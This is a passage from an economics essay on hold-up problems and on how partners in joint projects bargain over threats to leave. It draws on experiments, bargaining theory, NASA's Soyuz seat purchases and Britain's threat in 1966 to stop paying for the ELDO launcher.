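The groups were small, and only the rise in investment when sellers could write was statistically significant (p = 0.015). The rise when buyers could write might be chance (p = 0.125). In *Is There a Hold-up Problem?*, Ellingsen and Johannesson (2004) used a different game, in which both sides named their demands instead of the buyer making a proposal. Investment was again low without communication. Messages from one side helped the students agree, mostly on fair splits, and sellers did at least as well when the buyer wrote as when they wrote themselves.

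A sense of fairness can also lead to hold-up. *Hold-up induced by demand for fairness* reports an experiment using a game in which selfish players would have had no reason to hold each other up. Players still invested less than half the time, and hold-up was widespread. In a joint project, a partner may reopen the terms because it sincerely thinks they have become unfair, and the partner that has already invested loses just as much as it would if the motive were selfish.

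Hoppe and Schmitz (2011), in *Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?*, tested written agreements with 960 participants. They studied investments that directly benefit the other side, as when A improves a facility that B will use. In standard theory, a contract does not encourage such investments if the parties can renegotiate it later. In the experiment, option contracts, which give one side the right to trade on terms fixed in advance, raised investment significantly compared with no contract. An agreement that partners can renegotiate may still affect what they do, perhaps because people judge fairness against the signed terms.

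Some people may avoid depending on a partner even when they can expect to gain from it. In *Does the Fundamental Transformation Deter Trade?*, Engel and Helland (2020) asked 200 students in Bonn how much they would want for giving up a contract that paid 100 units with a probability of 80% and 10 units otherwise, for an average of 82. Students asked for slightly less than 82, mostly because they disliked risk. They asked for even less in two versions where another student could choose to take the missing 90 units, and about a quarter of participants showed this extra reluctance. In the version most like a real contract, where both students had agreed to the arrangement knowing that either might get the chance to exploit the other, the average price was no lower than when bad luck alone caused the loss.

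I would be careful about applying these results to governments. A finance minister negotiates over other people's money, and her colleagues will usually question her if she is generous. But unlike the students in Stockholm, ministers deal with the same partners for years, which gives them a reason to keep their promises.

### What firms do

Firms have an escape from hold-up that states lack, because they can make a component themselves or buy the company that makes it. If hold-up is a serious danger, they should do this more often when the investments are specific. Lafontaine and Slade collected studies that tested this prediction, mostly on manufacturers and their suppliers. Their results by kind of specificity were as follows (some studies appear in more than one row):

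| Kind of specificity | Studies | Significantly more in-house production | Significantly less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical equipment | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Skills and knowledge | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Capacity dedicated to one buyer | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Location | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Timing | 4 | 3 | 0 |

In naval shipbuilding, firms were more likely to do a job themselves when the rest of the work depended on that job being finished on time. They also tended to bring work in-house when it was complex or conditions were uncertain, which is when contracts leave the most gaps. Lafontaine and Slade call the weight of this evidence "overwhelming".

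The evidence for hold-up is mostly indirect. Studies show that firms avoid arrangements in which hold-up would be easy, but they seldom observe anyone being held up. Many measure specificity by asking managers to rate it. Most compare different firms or components at one time, so some unmeasured feature of the business may explain both the specific investment and the decision to produce in-house. In theory, specificity is dangerous only when contracts are incomplete, but very few studies test the two together. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* also argues on theoretical grounds that high specificity can favour staying separate when outside options matter and firms invest in several ways at once.

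Direct tests of the property-rights theory are rare, but one result from British manufacturing fits it well. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found that buyers and suppliers were more likely to be under one owner when the buyer's industry was research-intensive, but less likely when the supplier's was. The theory predicts this pattern if ownership should go to the partner whose investment matters most. Evidence from other supplier relationships is less favourable.

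Economists still disagree about a standard example, General Motors and Fisher Body. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy nearly all its closed car bodies from Fisher for ten years, at cost plus a percentage. The promise protected Fisher while it enlarged its plants. According to Klein, Crawford and Alchian, it also left General Motors vulnerable when demand for closed cars grew much faster than expected, because General Motors couldn't easily buy elsewhere and Fisher earned more when its costs were higher. They argue that Fisher exploited this by using too much labour and refusing to build plants next to those of General Motors, and that General Motors bought the rest of Fisher in 1926 to end the problem.

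Ronald Coase, who founded the study of why firms exist, rejected this account in 2000. He pointed out that General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919 and that Fisher had built plants near its customer. He thought General Motors completed the purchase mainly to bring the Fisher brothers into its management. Klein has defended the hold-up explanation. If Coase is right, economists have been illustrating hold-up with a case in which it didn't happen. The statistical evidence doesn't depend on this case, however. Lafontaine and Slade left the General Motors articles out of their tables because most of them are qualitative.

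### Political hold-up between states

A state can demand things a firm would have no use for. Suppose a country builds a port and a railway to sell ore to one powerful neighbour. The neighbour could ask for a lower price, but also for a vote at the United Nations or the closure of a foreign military base. *States Held Hostage* (Carnegie 2014) calls it a political hold-up problem when a state forgoes a productive investment because the investment would make it easier for another state to extract political concessions.

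This widens the range of things partners can bargain over. In the test facility example, B could take at most 90 million, the part of the facility's value that depended on B's cooperation. A would still refuse a political demand that hurt it more than refusing would, but a demand it accepts may be worth far more to B than the money. B may therefore threaten to withdraw over a matter unrelated to the facility, and an agreement that carefully divides the costs of testing engines gives A little protection against that.

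Carnegie tested the argument on the World Trade Organization (WTO), which helps governments enforce trade agreements. If fear of political hold-up prevents trade, membership should increase trade most between states with the most reason to distrust each other. She found that membership increased trade most between states that differed in power, type of government or alliances. It also increased trade in goods that depend heavily on contracts and raised investment in fixed capital. The last two findings matter because membership might increase trade simply by lowering tariffs, which wouldn't obviously favour goods that depend on contracts.

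Governments choose whether to join the WTO, however, which makes the effect of membership hard to separate from the reasons for joining. Two rivals that both join may already have been improving their relations. The results also concern trade, which usually involves many buyers and sellers, while a joint project may have only one possible supplier of an engine. A government that wins a trade dispute can eventually get permission to raise tariffs against the loser, but the members of a rocket project can seldom withhold anything comparable without damaging the rocket.

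### The price of a seat on Soyuz

NASA's purchases of seats on Russia's Soyuz spacecraft show how the price changed as one partner lost its alternative and later regained one. The large American investment in the International Space Station was of little use without astronauts on board. After the Space Shuttle retired in 2011, Soyuz was the only way to get them there, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station* (2019).

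| Soyuz seats | Price per seat | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $21.8 million | Business Insider |
| 2016 | $70.7 million | Spaceflight Now |
| Bought from Boeing in 2017 | $74.7 million | Lifeboat Foundation |
| Bought in 2018, for flights in 2019 and 2020 | $86 million | Lifeboat Foundation |

These figures all come originally from the Inspector General's audits. Business Insider's *Russia is squeezing NASA for more than $3.3 billion* gave the price for 2008 in a report on the 2016 audit, and Spaceflight Now took the price for 2016 from an audit published in 2014. The Lifeboat Foundation reproduced notes on the later purchases. The Russian news agency TASS quoted the 2019 audit's totals of 70 seats for $3.9 billion, an average of $55.4 million each.

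The price more than tripled between 2008 and 2016, and was almost four times its 2008 level by the last of these purchases. The sequence looks much like hold-up. NASA had expected American companies to carry its astronauts by 2015, but their spacecraft were years late, so it bought the two seats at $86 million.

Inflation explains little of the rise, since American consumer prices increased by only about 10% between 2008 and 2016. A more plausible cause is that Russia had to build more spacecraft after the station's permanent crew grew from three to six in 2009. The early price may also have been unusually low because Russia's space industry badly needed foreign money. Outsiders don't know Russia's actual costs, so they can't say how much of the increase was profit.

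The United States announced in 2004 that it would retire the Shuttle, and NASA ordered Soyuz seats years ahead, so Russia could raise its price for future seats while the Shuttle was still flying. A price rise before the Shuttle retired in 2011 could therefore be due to hold-up, but it could also be due to rising costs, and the timing alone doesn't show which.

NASA also bought seats from Boeing, which had received the right to sell them in a settlement with the Russian manufacturer over a failed joint venture. Boeing charged $74.7 million a seat, far above the 2008 price, even though it was an American company with no foreign-policy quarrel with NASA. This suggests that scarcity had much to do with the price, whoever was selling.

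NASA could probably have paid much more. It was spending $3 billion to $4 billion a year on the station, including transport, while six seats at $86 million each would cost $516 million. Russia might have asked for much more if it had been able to make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, but it also depended on NASA, for income and for the station, which neither country could easily run alone. The outcome looks more like two partners dividing the surplus than like one taking all of it.

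*Here's How Much NASA Is Paying Per Seat on SpaceX's Crew Dragon* gives the Inspector General's estimates for the American alternatives as about $55 million a seat on Crew Dragon and $90 million on Boeing's Starliner. At $86 million, a Soyuz seat therefore cost much more than one on Crew Dragon and slightly less than one on Starliner. However, NASA was paying for newly developed spacecraft, whereas Soyuz had been flying since the 1960s.

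Crew Dragon first carried astronauts in May 2020, the same month NASA bought one more Soyuz seat, for about $90 million, as insurance against further delays. In July 2022 NASA and Roscosmos agreed to exchange seats, so that Russians fly on American spacecraft and Americans on Soyuz without either side paying. This is roughly what bargaining theory predicts once NASA has its own way to reach the station. But both agencies also wanted a crew member on the station if the other's spacecraft stopped flying, and the war in Ukraine had made large payments to Russia politically awkward, so Crew Dragon may not fully explain the exchange.

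While NASA was trying to escape Russia's power over it, its own suppliers gained some of the same power. *NASA IG Worries About Commercial Crew Schedule, Says NASA “Overpaid” Boeing* reports that NASA paid Boeing almost $300 million more than their fixed-price contract required, and that the Inspector General criticised the payment. More recently, the NASA Office of Inspector General has warned about the agency's dependence on a single launch provider, an American company.

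## Why do the remaining members concede, and how much?

A partner will pay no more to keep another from leaving than it would lose if the other left. For NASA, that loss was probably far greater than the price of its Soyuz seats. How far the payment falls below this limit depends on how the partners bargain, and sometimes the remaining members refuse to pay at all.

### The ceiling

Suppose that countries A and B are building a satellite launcher together. A expects to spend 400 million euros in all, and the finished launcher will be worth 500 million to it. If B leaves, A can cancel the project or pay someone else to do the rest of B's work. Here is how A's position might change over time (in millions of euros):

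| Stage | A has spent | A must still spend | A's gain from finishing with B | Extra cost of replacing B | A's gain without B | Most A would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 400 | 100 | 150 | 0 (cancels) | 100 |
| Midway | 200 | 200 | 300 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Near the end | 350 | 50 | 450 | 30 | 420 | 30 |

The ceiling is A's gain from finishing with B minus its gain without B. Both gains count only the value still to come and the costs still to be met, so past spending doesn't affect the ceiling. If A had wasted another 100 million on a failed engine before the midway point, it would still pay up to 150 million to keep B. The ceiling rises between the start and the midway point because A has less left to pay for the same launcher, so it would lose more if B left.

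It falls again once B has done most of its work. It can also fall to zero midway through a project. If a cheaper commercial rocket reduces the launcher's value to 150 million at that point, A has to spend another 200 million to get something worth 150 million. A should then cancel whether B stays or not, even though it has already spent 200 million.

Non-financial losses also increase the maximum that the remaining members will concede. A government may fear damage to an alliance, embarrassment at home if the project collapses, or the leaver joining a rival.

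### Two ways to split 100

Now suppose that A and B will gain 100 in total by finishing together, after all the costs still to be met. A gets nothing if B leaves, so A's ceiling is the whole 100. B could get 40 elsewhere. One way to divide the 100 is to give B its 40 and split the remaining 60 equally:

$$40 + \frac{100 - 40}{2} = 70.$$

Gehlbach's model and the test facility example both used this calculation, which assumes that B receives its fallback of 40 while the talks continue. A country has such a fallback if it hires out its test stand to other customers during the negotiations.

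Often, though, B can collect the 40 only by leaving for good, and then the threat to leave may be empty. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) explains why with a model in which two sides take turns making offers. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of an agreement by 10%. If A makes the first offer, A gets 52.6 and B gets 47.4. B could refuse and get 52.6 with its own offer in the next round, but the delay would reduce the value of that share to 47.4, so B gains nothing by waiting.

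If B can walk out with 40 after refusing an offer, it would still rather wait for the next round, which is worth 47.4 to it. A knows this, so it doesn't raise its offer. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and each side gets 50.

Under the outside-option principle, an outside option changes the agreement only if it is worth more than its owner would get by bargaining without it. If B would get 50 without an outside option but could get 60 by leaving, A would have to give B 60 to keep it from leaving. A would give no more than that, because B has no better threat.

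| B's outside option | B's share if the option is a fallback | B's share under the outside-option principle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

Under the outside-option principle, B gains nothing by improving its alternative from 20 to 40, although the negotiation manual *Getting to Yes*, quoted in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022), advises bargainers to improve their best alternative because it is the main source of their power. The principle also suggests that Boeing's Starliner, which cost slightly more per seat than Soyuz, would have given NASA little leverage over the Soyuz price, whereas the much cheaper Crew Dragon would have given it a lot.

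The principle also makes a more general design a weaker defence against hold-up. In the test facility example, such a design was worth 90 with B's engine and 40 without it, which brought A 65 and covered its cost of 60. But if A must break with B for good before it can use the facility for anything else, A gets only half of 90, or 45, and doesn't build. A general design then helps A only if the facility is worth more than 60 to other users.

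Whether an alternative counts as a fallback depends on what puts pressure on the two sides to agree. Binmore and colleagues distinguish three ways talks can fail: a player leaves, the talks go on forever, or an outside event ends them. In a wage dispute, the fallback is what each side receives while the strike lasts. If the players mainly fear that an outside event will end the talks, the fallback is what they would get afterwards. So if a government might lose an election before it can sign, B's 40 could be worth 70 after all, even if B would never choose to leave.

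The more patient partner also gets a larger share. In the same model, if A discounts the future at twice B's rate, B gets about 67 even without an outside option, so an option worth 60 would add nothing. A finance ministry that needs a signed budget by December is in A's position.

The principle also depends on the order of events. It assumes that a player hears an offer before leaving, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues report that if a player can instead make an offer and leave as soon as the other side refuses, the threat to leave works in some equilibria but not in others. *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995) examines a game in which one player, B, must decide whether to opt out at the same moment as the other, A, makes a claim. If B opts out with 40 because it expects A to claim more than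 60, A gets nothing and the two together lose 60.

### What happens in experiments

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) objected that economists often put outside options into the surplus-splitting formula without asking whether anyone would use them. In *An outside option experiment*, they tested this conventional rule in the laboratory against the rule that an option is irrelevant unless the bargainer would actually take it. The alternative rule performed well compared with the conventional one.

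However, people may also split money equally because they think it is fair. When B's option is 40, both this sense of fairness and the outside-option principle predict a 50–50 split. *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017) examines how strongly equal shares attract people. Subjects first did a repetitive task, and their performance determined how much they would get if the bargaining failed. These payments were fallbacks, so in theory an extra 10 should have added 5 to a subject's share.

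In one version of the experiment, the two members of a pair each made a single demand at the same time, and received only their fallbacks if the demands added up to more than the total. In the other, they could exchange proposals freely until time ran out. In both versions, subjects with a good fallback generally gained less from it than the theory predicts, and they gained the least in the single-demand version when neither fallback exceeded half of the total. Subjects came close to using their full power only when they bargained freely and one fallback was worth more than half. A 50–50 split would then have given the stronger subject less than the fallback, which presumably made it harder to defend as fair.

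Anbarci and Feltovich also describe an earlier experiment by Elizabeth Hoffman and Matthew Spitzer in which some subjects could get about 80% of the money without an agreement, yet many still agreed to equal shares. The subjects bargained face to face and had to sign a record of the agreement together, which is closer to how ministers negotiate than bargaining anonymously by computer.

Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found less support for the theory in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, which varied outside options together with the cost of delay, the risk of breakdown and who moved first. The data largely refuted the theory's predictions, and outcomes were often inefficient. Players without an outside option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. Behaviour still tended to differ where the predictions differed, so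 the theory was partly right about the direction.

These experiments suggest that a partner in a joint project will probably gain little by pointing to an alternative worth less than its present share, either because the threat is empty or because equal shares look fair. Once the alternative is better than an equal split, the others have to take it into account, and it matters much more whether it is a fallback or requires a permanent exit.

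### Ownership can discourage investment

In the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore, owning an asset encourages a partner to invest, because the owner can still use the asset if talks fail. De Meza and Lockwood (1998), in *Does asset ownership always motivate managers?*, found that this effect depends on the bargaining rule. The theory holds if the partners can use their alternatives while they negotiate. If taking an alternative ends the negotiations, a partner with an important investment to make should sometimes not own the assets it works with.

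*Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) illustrates this with a chef and a skipper who offer cruises on a yacht. The skipper can spend 11 on researching a better route, which raises the cruise's revenue from 80 to 100. If they separate, a skipper who owns the yacht earns 60 with the research and 50 without it, and one who doesn't own it earns 20 either way. The chef earns 50 with the yacht and 20 without it. The skipper's income, before the cost of the research, is as follows:

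| Bargaining rule | Owner of the yacht | Skipper's income without research | Skipper's income with research | Gain | Does the skipper invest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | Skipper | 55 | 70 | 15 | Yes |
| Split the surplus | Chef | 25 | 35 | 10 | No |
| Outside-option principle | Skipper | 50 | 60 | 10 | No |
| Outside-option principle | Chef | 30 | 50 | 20 | Yes |

Under the outside-option principle, when the skipper owns the yacht, the chef pays just enough to stop the skipper leaving. The research then raises the skipper's income only by the 10 it adds to a solo cruise. When the chef owns the yacht, she gets a fixed 50 and the skipper keeps the rest. All 20 of the extra revenue from the research goes to the skipper, so the skipper does the research.

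This reversal disappears if part of the investment stays in the yacht. Suppose the skipper also modifies the keel, which raises the investment's total cost to 16 and makes the yacht worth 10 more to whoever sails it alone. If the chef owns the yacht, her outside option rises from 50 to 60 when the skipper invests. The skipper's income then rises only from 30 to 40, which is too small a gain to cover the cost, so the skipper doesn't invest. If the skipper owns the yacht, the skipper's outside option rises from 50 to 70, and the skipper invests. For a rocket project, this suggests that a country should own a test stand if its engineers' improvements will be built into the stand. If their work mostly gives them knowledge that they take home, another partner might be the better owner.

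Two experiments partly support the theory. In *Specific investments, holdup, and the outside option principle* (2003), the partner that didn't invest sometimes had an outside option good enough to fix its income. The other partner should then have invested efficiently, but it invested less than that. When the option was too poor to matter, hold-up was less of a problem than predicted. Sonnemans, Oosterbeek and Sloof (2001) found that investment responded to fallbacks and outside options roughly as the theory predicts, but was higher on average than predicted. Subjects rewarded partners who had invested more, and the investors expected them to.

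### Three members

With three members, what each one can demand also depends on what the others could do without it. A common way to calculate shares is the Shapley value. Each member's share is the value it adds when it joins, averaged over all the possible orders in which the members could join one at a time.

Suppose that A, B and C can make 120 together. A and B can make 90 without C, and A and C can make 30 without B. Every other group makes nothing, so nobody can do anything without A. If A joins first and then B and C, A adds 0, B adds 90 and C adds the last 30. The six orders give these results, first as described and then with a substitute for B that lets A and C make 80 without it:

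| Order | A adds | B adds | C adds | A adds, with substitute | B adds, with substitute | C adds, with substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 90 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 90 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 80 |
| B, A, C | 90 | 0 | 30 | 90 | 0 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 90 | 0 | 80 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 120 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 360 | 270 | 90 | 410 | 170 | 140 |
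| Share (total ÷ 6) | 60 | 45 | 15 | 68.3 | 28.3 | 23.3 |

B's share falls from 45 to 28.3, although its own outside option is zero in both cases. The others benefit from the substitute even if they never use it. With it available, they would lose 40 rather than 90 if B left, which lowers the most they will concede to keep B.

The Shapley value is an average and doesn't forecast what each player will get. Binmore and colleagues describe a version of the game in which three players take turns and must all agree. If a round of delay reduces the value by no more than half, any division can be an equilibrium. They also give an example in which the Shapley value assigns a share to a spare partner. A seller owns something worth 2 to one buyer and 1 to another. The seller will trade with the buyer who values it more, but the Shapley value still gives the other buyer about 0.17. If the seller and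 the first buyer can make a deal between themselves, the second buyer gets nothing.

Many states also bargain as part of a bloc. *How outside options are incorporated into payoff distributions* (2026) considers how members of existing groups should share the value of partnerships they could form across those groups. Suppose that three European governments work together, and that bringing in Japan would add 60 units of value, but only if all four take part. Under one rule, each government can claim 15. Under another, the 60 is first split equally between the European bloc and Japan, so Japan can claim 30 and each European government 10.

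### Why members may refuse

Suppose that B's exit would cost A 60, and B asks for 20 to stay. A would be better off paying if B asked only once, but B can ask again when the next budget is due. If B makes the same demand in each of the next three years, A will pay 80 in total, which is more than B's exit would have cost. A can't solve this by paying now and refusing next year, because it would lose the 20 and still bear the cost of B's exit then.

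The danger of further demands is greatest early in a project, when B will be hard to replace for years. A loses more by conceding than by letting B leave if the demands it expects add up to more than the cost of B's exit. Near the end of the launcher project described above, A would pay 30 million at most, and B has few chances left to ask for more. A can also choose a form of payment that makes B less likely to make new demands. A new work package that requires B to build a specialised factory gives B more to lose by leaving, which a cash payment does not.

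Other members may want the same terms. If B gets 20 from A, and C and D then get 20 each, A has paid 60 to prevent a loss of 60. This problem is worst when the concession is public, the members' circumstances are similar and the others could also leave. If C would lose heavily by leaving, A doesn't have to pay just because C complains, unless C has a veto or A needs its goodwill. A can limit imitation by tying the concession to something that applies only to B, such as a currency crisis. Cutting contributions for any member that finds its share too high would be much more expensive.

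B may also be bluffing. In Ellingsen and Johannesson's experiment, most sellers did not carry out their threats when buyers ignored them. If A thinks the chance that B will leave is $p$, A loses $60p$ on average by refusing and 20 for certain by conceding, so it should refuse if $p$ is below one third. This threshold rises as B asks for more.

A partner that threatens to leave can't easily prove it has a good alternative by describing it, because a partner with a poor one would make the same claim. The remaining members can match their offer to the partner's real alternative only if demanding a large concession carries some risk that the talks will fail. Members that never let anyone leave will therefore probably make concessions to some partners that would have stayed without them.

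B could make its threat more believable by opening talks with another consortium, but this may annoy its partners. Morita and Servátka (2014) studied a game in which a selfish seller would invest in its outside option to improve its bargaining position. They expected buyers to see this investment as opportunistic and feel less goodwill towards the seller, and their results broadly supported this. Partners that feel cheated may refuse a demand they could afford to meet.

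A rough formula combines the three reasons. Let $d$ be the demand, $D$ the loss if B leaves, and $p$ the chance that B means it. If A expects B to repeat the demand $r$ times and $m$ other members to get the same concession, A should concede when

$$d(1 + r + m) < pD.$$

With $d = 10$, $D = 60$ and $p = 0.75$, the right-hand side is 45. A should concede if it expects one repeat and two imitators, for a total of 40, and refuse if it also expects a third imitator, for a total of 50. Real demands will differ in size and timing, but the formula shows why a government might reject a request for 10 when the exit would cost it 60.

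### Who pays for the concession

The remaining members seldom lose equally when a partner leaves. In the first version of the three-member example, A and C could still make 30 without B, and the Shapley value would give them 15 each. A's share would fall from 60 to 15, but C would get 15 either way. A should therefore be willing to pay up to 45 to keep B, and C should be willing to pay nothing. With the substitute, A and C could make 80 without B and take 40 each. A would lose 28.3 if B left, and C would gain 16.7. The member that could replace B is therefore likely to advise the others to let B go.

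A cost-sharing formula can block a concession that would benefit the members as a group. Suppose that three members would lose 30, 20 and 10 if a fourth left, and the fourth wants 36 to stay. Together they would lose 60, so they gain by paying 36. If they split the 36 equally, each owes 12, and the third member refuses because it would lose only 10 if the fourth left. If they pay in proportion to their losses, they owe 18, 12 and 6, and each pays less than it would lose. ELDO's members had to redistribute costs in this way when Britain threatened to leave.

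Paying in proportion to losses gives each member a reason to understate its loss. The member that would lose 10 may offer nothing, since the other two would lose 50 together and can cover the leaver's demand of 36 without its help. If the leaver asks for 55 instead, the other two need at least 5 from the third member. They may not know whether its refusal is genuine, and the leaver may go while they argue about the last 5. If every member must consent to a budget change, even one that would lose nothing from the exit can withhold consent until it is paid.

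## Do threats to leave win concessions in practice?

Most data on exits cover international organisations in general, where a joint project such as ELDO is one case among hundreds. They help show how often states leave and what kind of state does so, but are much less useful for finding out whether threats work. The records of a single project can help more with that question. In June 1966 Britain told its ELDO partners that it would stop paying, and a month later they cut its share of the costs by about 30%.

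### How often states leave

No central register of withdrawals exists, because each organisation announces membership changes in its own way. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, therefore searched a large database of news reports, since exits usually make the news, and added evidence from archives and other studies. They counted only treaty-based organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, a definition that ELDO fits.

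They found 488 exits between 1914 and 2022, across 198 countries and 534 organisations. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a state out. The remaining 387 were withdrawals, only three or four a year worldwide. The rate hasn't risen recently.

States are more likely to withdraw when their preferred policies have moved away from those of the other members and when they are losing power relative to them. The second pattern makes sense if states use withdrawal to bargain, because a state that expects to be weaker in five years has a reason to press its demands now, while a rising state can wait. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no systematic link between withdrawal and populism or nationalism, and countries weren't more likely to leave organisations with tough enforcement.

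About half of the states that left later came back. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962 after reforms, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. Rejoining a body like this mostly means paying the dues and sending a delegate. A government rejoining a rocket project after three years would have to rebuild a team of engineers, and its partners might have cancelled the project by then.

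Leaving seems to damage states' reputations more than their finances. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that investors see countries that withdraw as riskier, and that other states become less likely to sign treaties with them. The material losses were limited on average, at least for economic organisations. One of their explanations is that states choose carefully which organisations to leave. If so, the average loss is a poor guide to what a state would lose by leaving a project it depends on.

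*When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) followed 532 organisations over about a century and found that withdrawals in general did not make an organisation more likely to die, though the withdrawal of a founding member did. Surprisingly, organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, perhaps because the remaining members reformed the organisation or cooperated more closely. Recovery would be harder in a joint project where the departing member builds the engine.

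### How many threats succeed

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, states do not carry out about 90% of their threats to withdraw. The share of threats that win concessions could be lower. A state may stay because the others gave it what it wanted, but it may also stay because it was bluffing and they ignored it, or because a new government lost interest in the quarrel.

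Some threats have clearly won concessions. In 2018 the United States announced that it would leave the Universal Postal Union, which sets the terms on which countries deliver each other's mail. It negotiated lower costs and cancelled its withdrawal before the waiting period ended. The evidence is weaker for Donald Trump's threat in the same year to leave NATO. Other members sped up their increases in defence spending, but they had already agreed on a spending target in 2014, so part of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

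Panke, Grundsfeld and Tverskoi (2025) counted more than 120 threats and more than 50 actual exits from regional organisations since 1945. If most of those exits followed a threat, states carried out far more than 10% of their threats. The two rates probably differ because studies define threats differently, so a minister's angry remark to a newspaper might count in one but not in another.

Panke and her colleagues also used exploratory case studies to examine what happened to the organisations afterwards. The members often responded by strengthening the organisation. Whether they did so depended on how much pressure the threat created, on outside events, and on how power and preferences were spread among the members. However, a stronger organisation is not necessarily a concession, because a state that threatened to leave over the organisation having too much power would regard it as a defeat.

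Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied when threats to leave succeed in a 2023 article, *When Do Withdrawal Threats Achieve Reform in Intergovernmental Organizations?* In later work, they cite it when saying that a threat can bring reform before any state leaves, and that the conditions for this are "quite nuanced". They add that states use such threats sparingly, because a state that makes too many empty threats stops being believed.

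Any success rate based on public threats has a selection problem. Suppose that 100 members have a grievance. In 40 cases everyone can see that the member could easily leave, so the others give way before it says anything. In another 20, a minister mentions leaving in a private meeting and gets a concession. The last 40 members threaten in public, and 10 of them win something. A researcher working from newspapers would find that threats succeed 25% of the time, although the possibility of exit won a concession in 70 of the 100 cases. Clark and colleagues' model predicts that nobody will see cases like the first 40.

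The record can also overstate how often threats work, because governments like to publicise threats that worked and have good reason to keep quiet about private ones that failed. It isn't clear whether this bias or the opposite one is larger.

Most of these organisations also involve little relationship-specific investment. A country that leaves the International Tropical Timber Organization gives up its vote and stops paying dues, but no factory loses value as a result. In a joint project both sides usually have much more to lose, and the general data can't show whether this makes threats more or less effective.

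### How Britain came to pay 38.79%

ELDO grew out of a British proposal to use Blue Streak, a missile Britain had cancelled as a weapon in 1960, as the first stage of a European satellite launcher. France would build the second stage, West Germany the third and Italy the test satellite. Belgium would provide the ground station for guidance, and the Netherlands the radio links that transmitted data on the rocket's performance. Australia contributed the launch range at Woomera instead of money.

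Britain had meant to pay about 25% of the cost of a joint European launcher based on its Blue Streak rocket, but it ended up paying 38.79% (Krige and Russo, 2000, *A History of the European Space Agency, 1958–1987*). While the government looked for partners in 1960 and 1961, it was spending hundreds of thousands of pounds a month to keep Blue Streak going, and critics at home accused it of wasting money. The other governments had spent nothing and could take their time. Each concession Britain made brought in another partner and made it harder for Britain to abandon the scheme.

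Britain also hoped that the project would help it join the European Economic Community (EEC). President de Gaulle of France vetoed Britain's application in January 1963, before the ELDO convention had come into force.

In 1961 Britain had a sunk investment and needed partners. By 1966 the partners had sunk investments of their own and needed Britain. Blue Streak had flown successfully, but the French and German stages had yet to fly under their own power on top of it, and they would need an expensive redesign to fly on anything else.

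The estimated cost had meanwhile more than doubled, from the £70 million the members had agreed on (196 million units of account, each worth one US dollar) to £158 million. The British Minister of Aviation, Fred Mulley, gave Parliament the new figure in June 1966 (Hansard, 1966). He said that before ELDO existed, Britain had spent about £65 million on Blue Streak work that was directly useful to the project, and that it had since paid £31 million of the £80 million the members had spent. Britain's total was almost twice what all the other members had spent on ELDO together.

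### The crisis of 1966

France was the first to try to change the programme from inside. In January 1965 it proposed stopping most of the work on the first launcher and going straight to a more powerful one. A working group found that this would save at most 130 million units out of 455 million, and would leave several members with little to do for three to five years. Most of the group suggested dropping the French second stage instead, which would save about 50 million, but its French members refused. All the members could see that the programme cost too much, but each cheaper version took work away from at least one of them.

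*National prestige and in(ter)dependence* (Butler, 2016), a thesis based on British government archives, shows that Britain went further, with the Cabinet deciding in December 1965 to end the British commitment at the earliest opportunity. The Treasury wanted the savings. The Foreign Secretary, Michael Stewart, objected that leaving would damage relations with the governments of the European Economic Community, which Britain still hoped to join, but he was outnumbered.

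Britain's first attempt failed. At a meeting of the ELDO Council that month, its delegate tried to limit the 1966 budget to the first few months of the year. The Australians replied that they would allow no more work at Woomera after 31 December without a firm guarantee that they would recover their costs. Nearly 500 British scientists would have had to go home, so Britain approved the budget for the whole year. Australia paid no cash share, but its control of the range gave it enough leverage for the time being.

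In February the British government told its partners in a memorandum that it doubted ELDO would produce anything worthwhile. Mulley explained these doubts to a conference of ministers in April, saying that the launcher would be obsolescent by 1969 and that American rockets would be cheaper and better. He argued that a government that would stop such a project at home should be willing to stop it abroad and "cut our losses".

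The other ministers agreed that costs were out of control, but they wanted a launcher so that they wouldn't have to depend on the United States to launch communications satellites that might compete with American ones. Several also saw British membership of ELDO as a step towards British membership of the EEC.

The Italian minister, Rubinacci, argued that stopping would cost about as much as finishing. Part of his case rested on money already spent, but cancelling contracts does cost money, and the firms had enlarged their plants for this work. In 1965 the working group had estimated that ending the first launcher, while keeping what a later one would need, would cost about 245 million units. Later that year the Council estimated that completing the first launcher would cost 335 million. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that Rubinacci was right that stopping would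 be expensive and exaggerated how expensive.

France also made a threat, with its representative saying that the country was tempted to build a launcher alone. But it would stay, and buy two of ELDO's launchers, if the members jointly promised to deliver them and accepted penalty clauses for anyone who defaulted. Each supplier's duties would continue after it had finished developing its own part, a condition aimed at Britain, which had already finished. France also insisted that operational launches move from Australia to its new base at Kourou in French Guiana.

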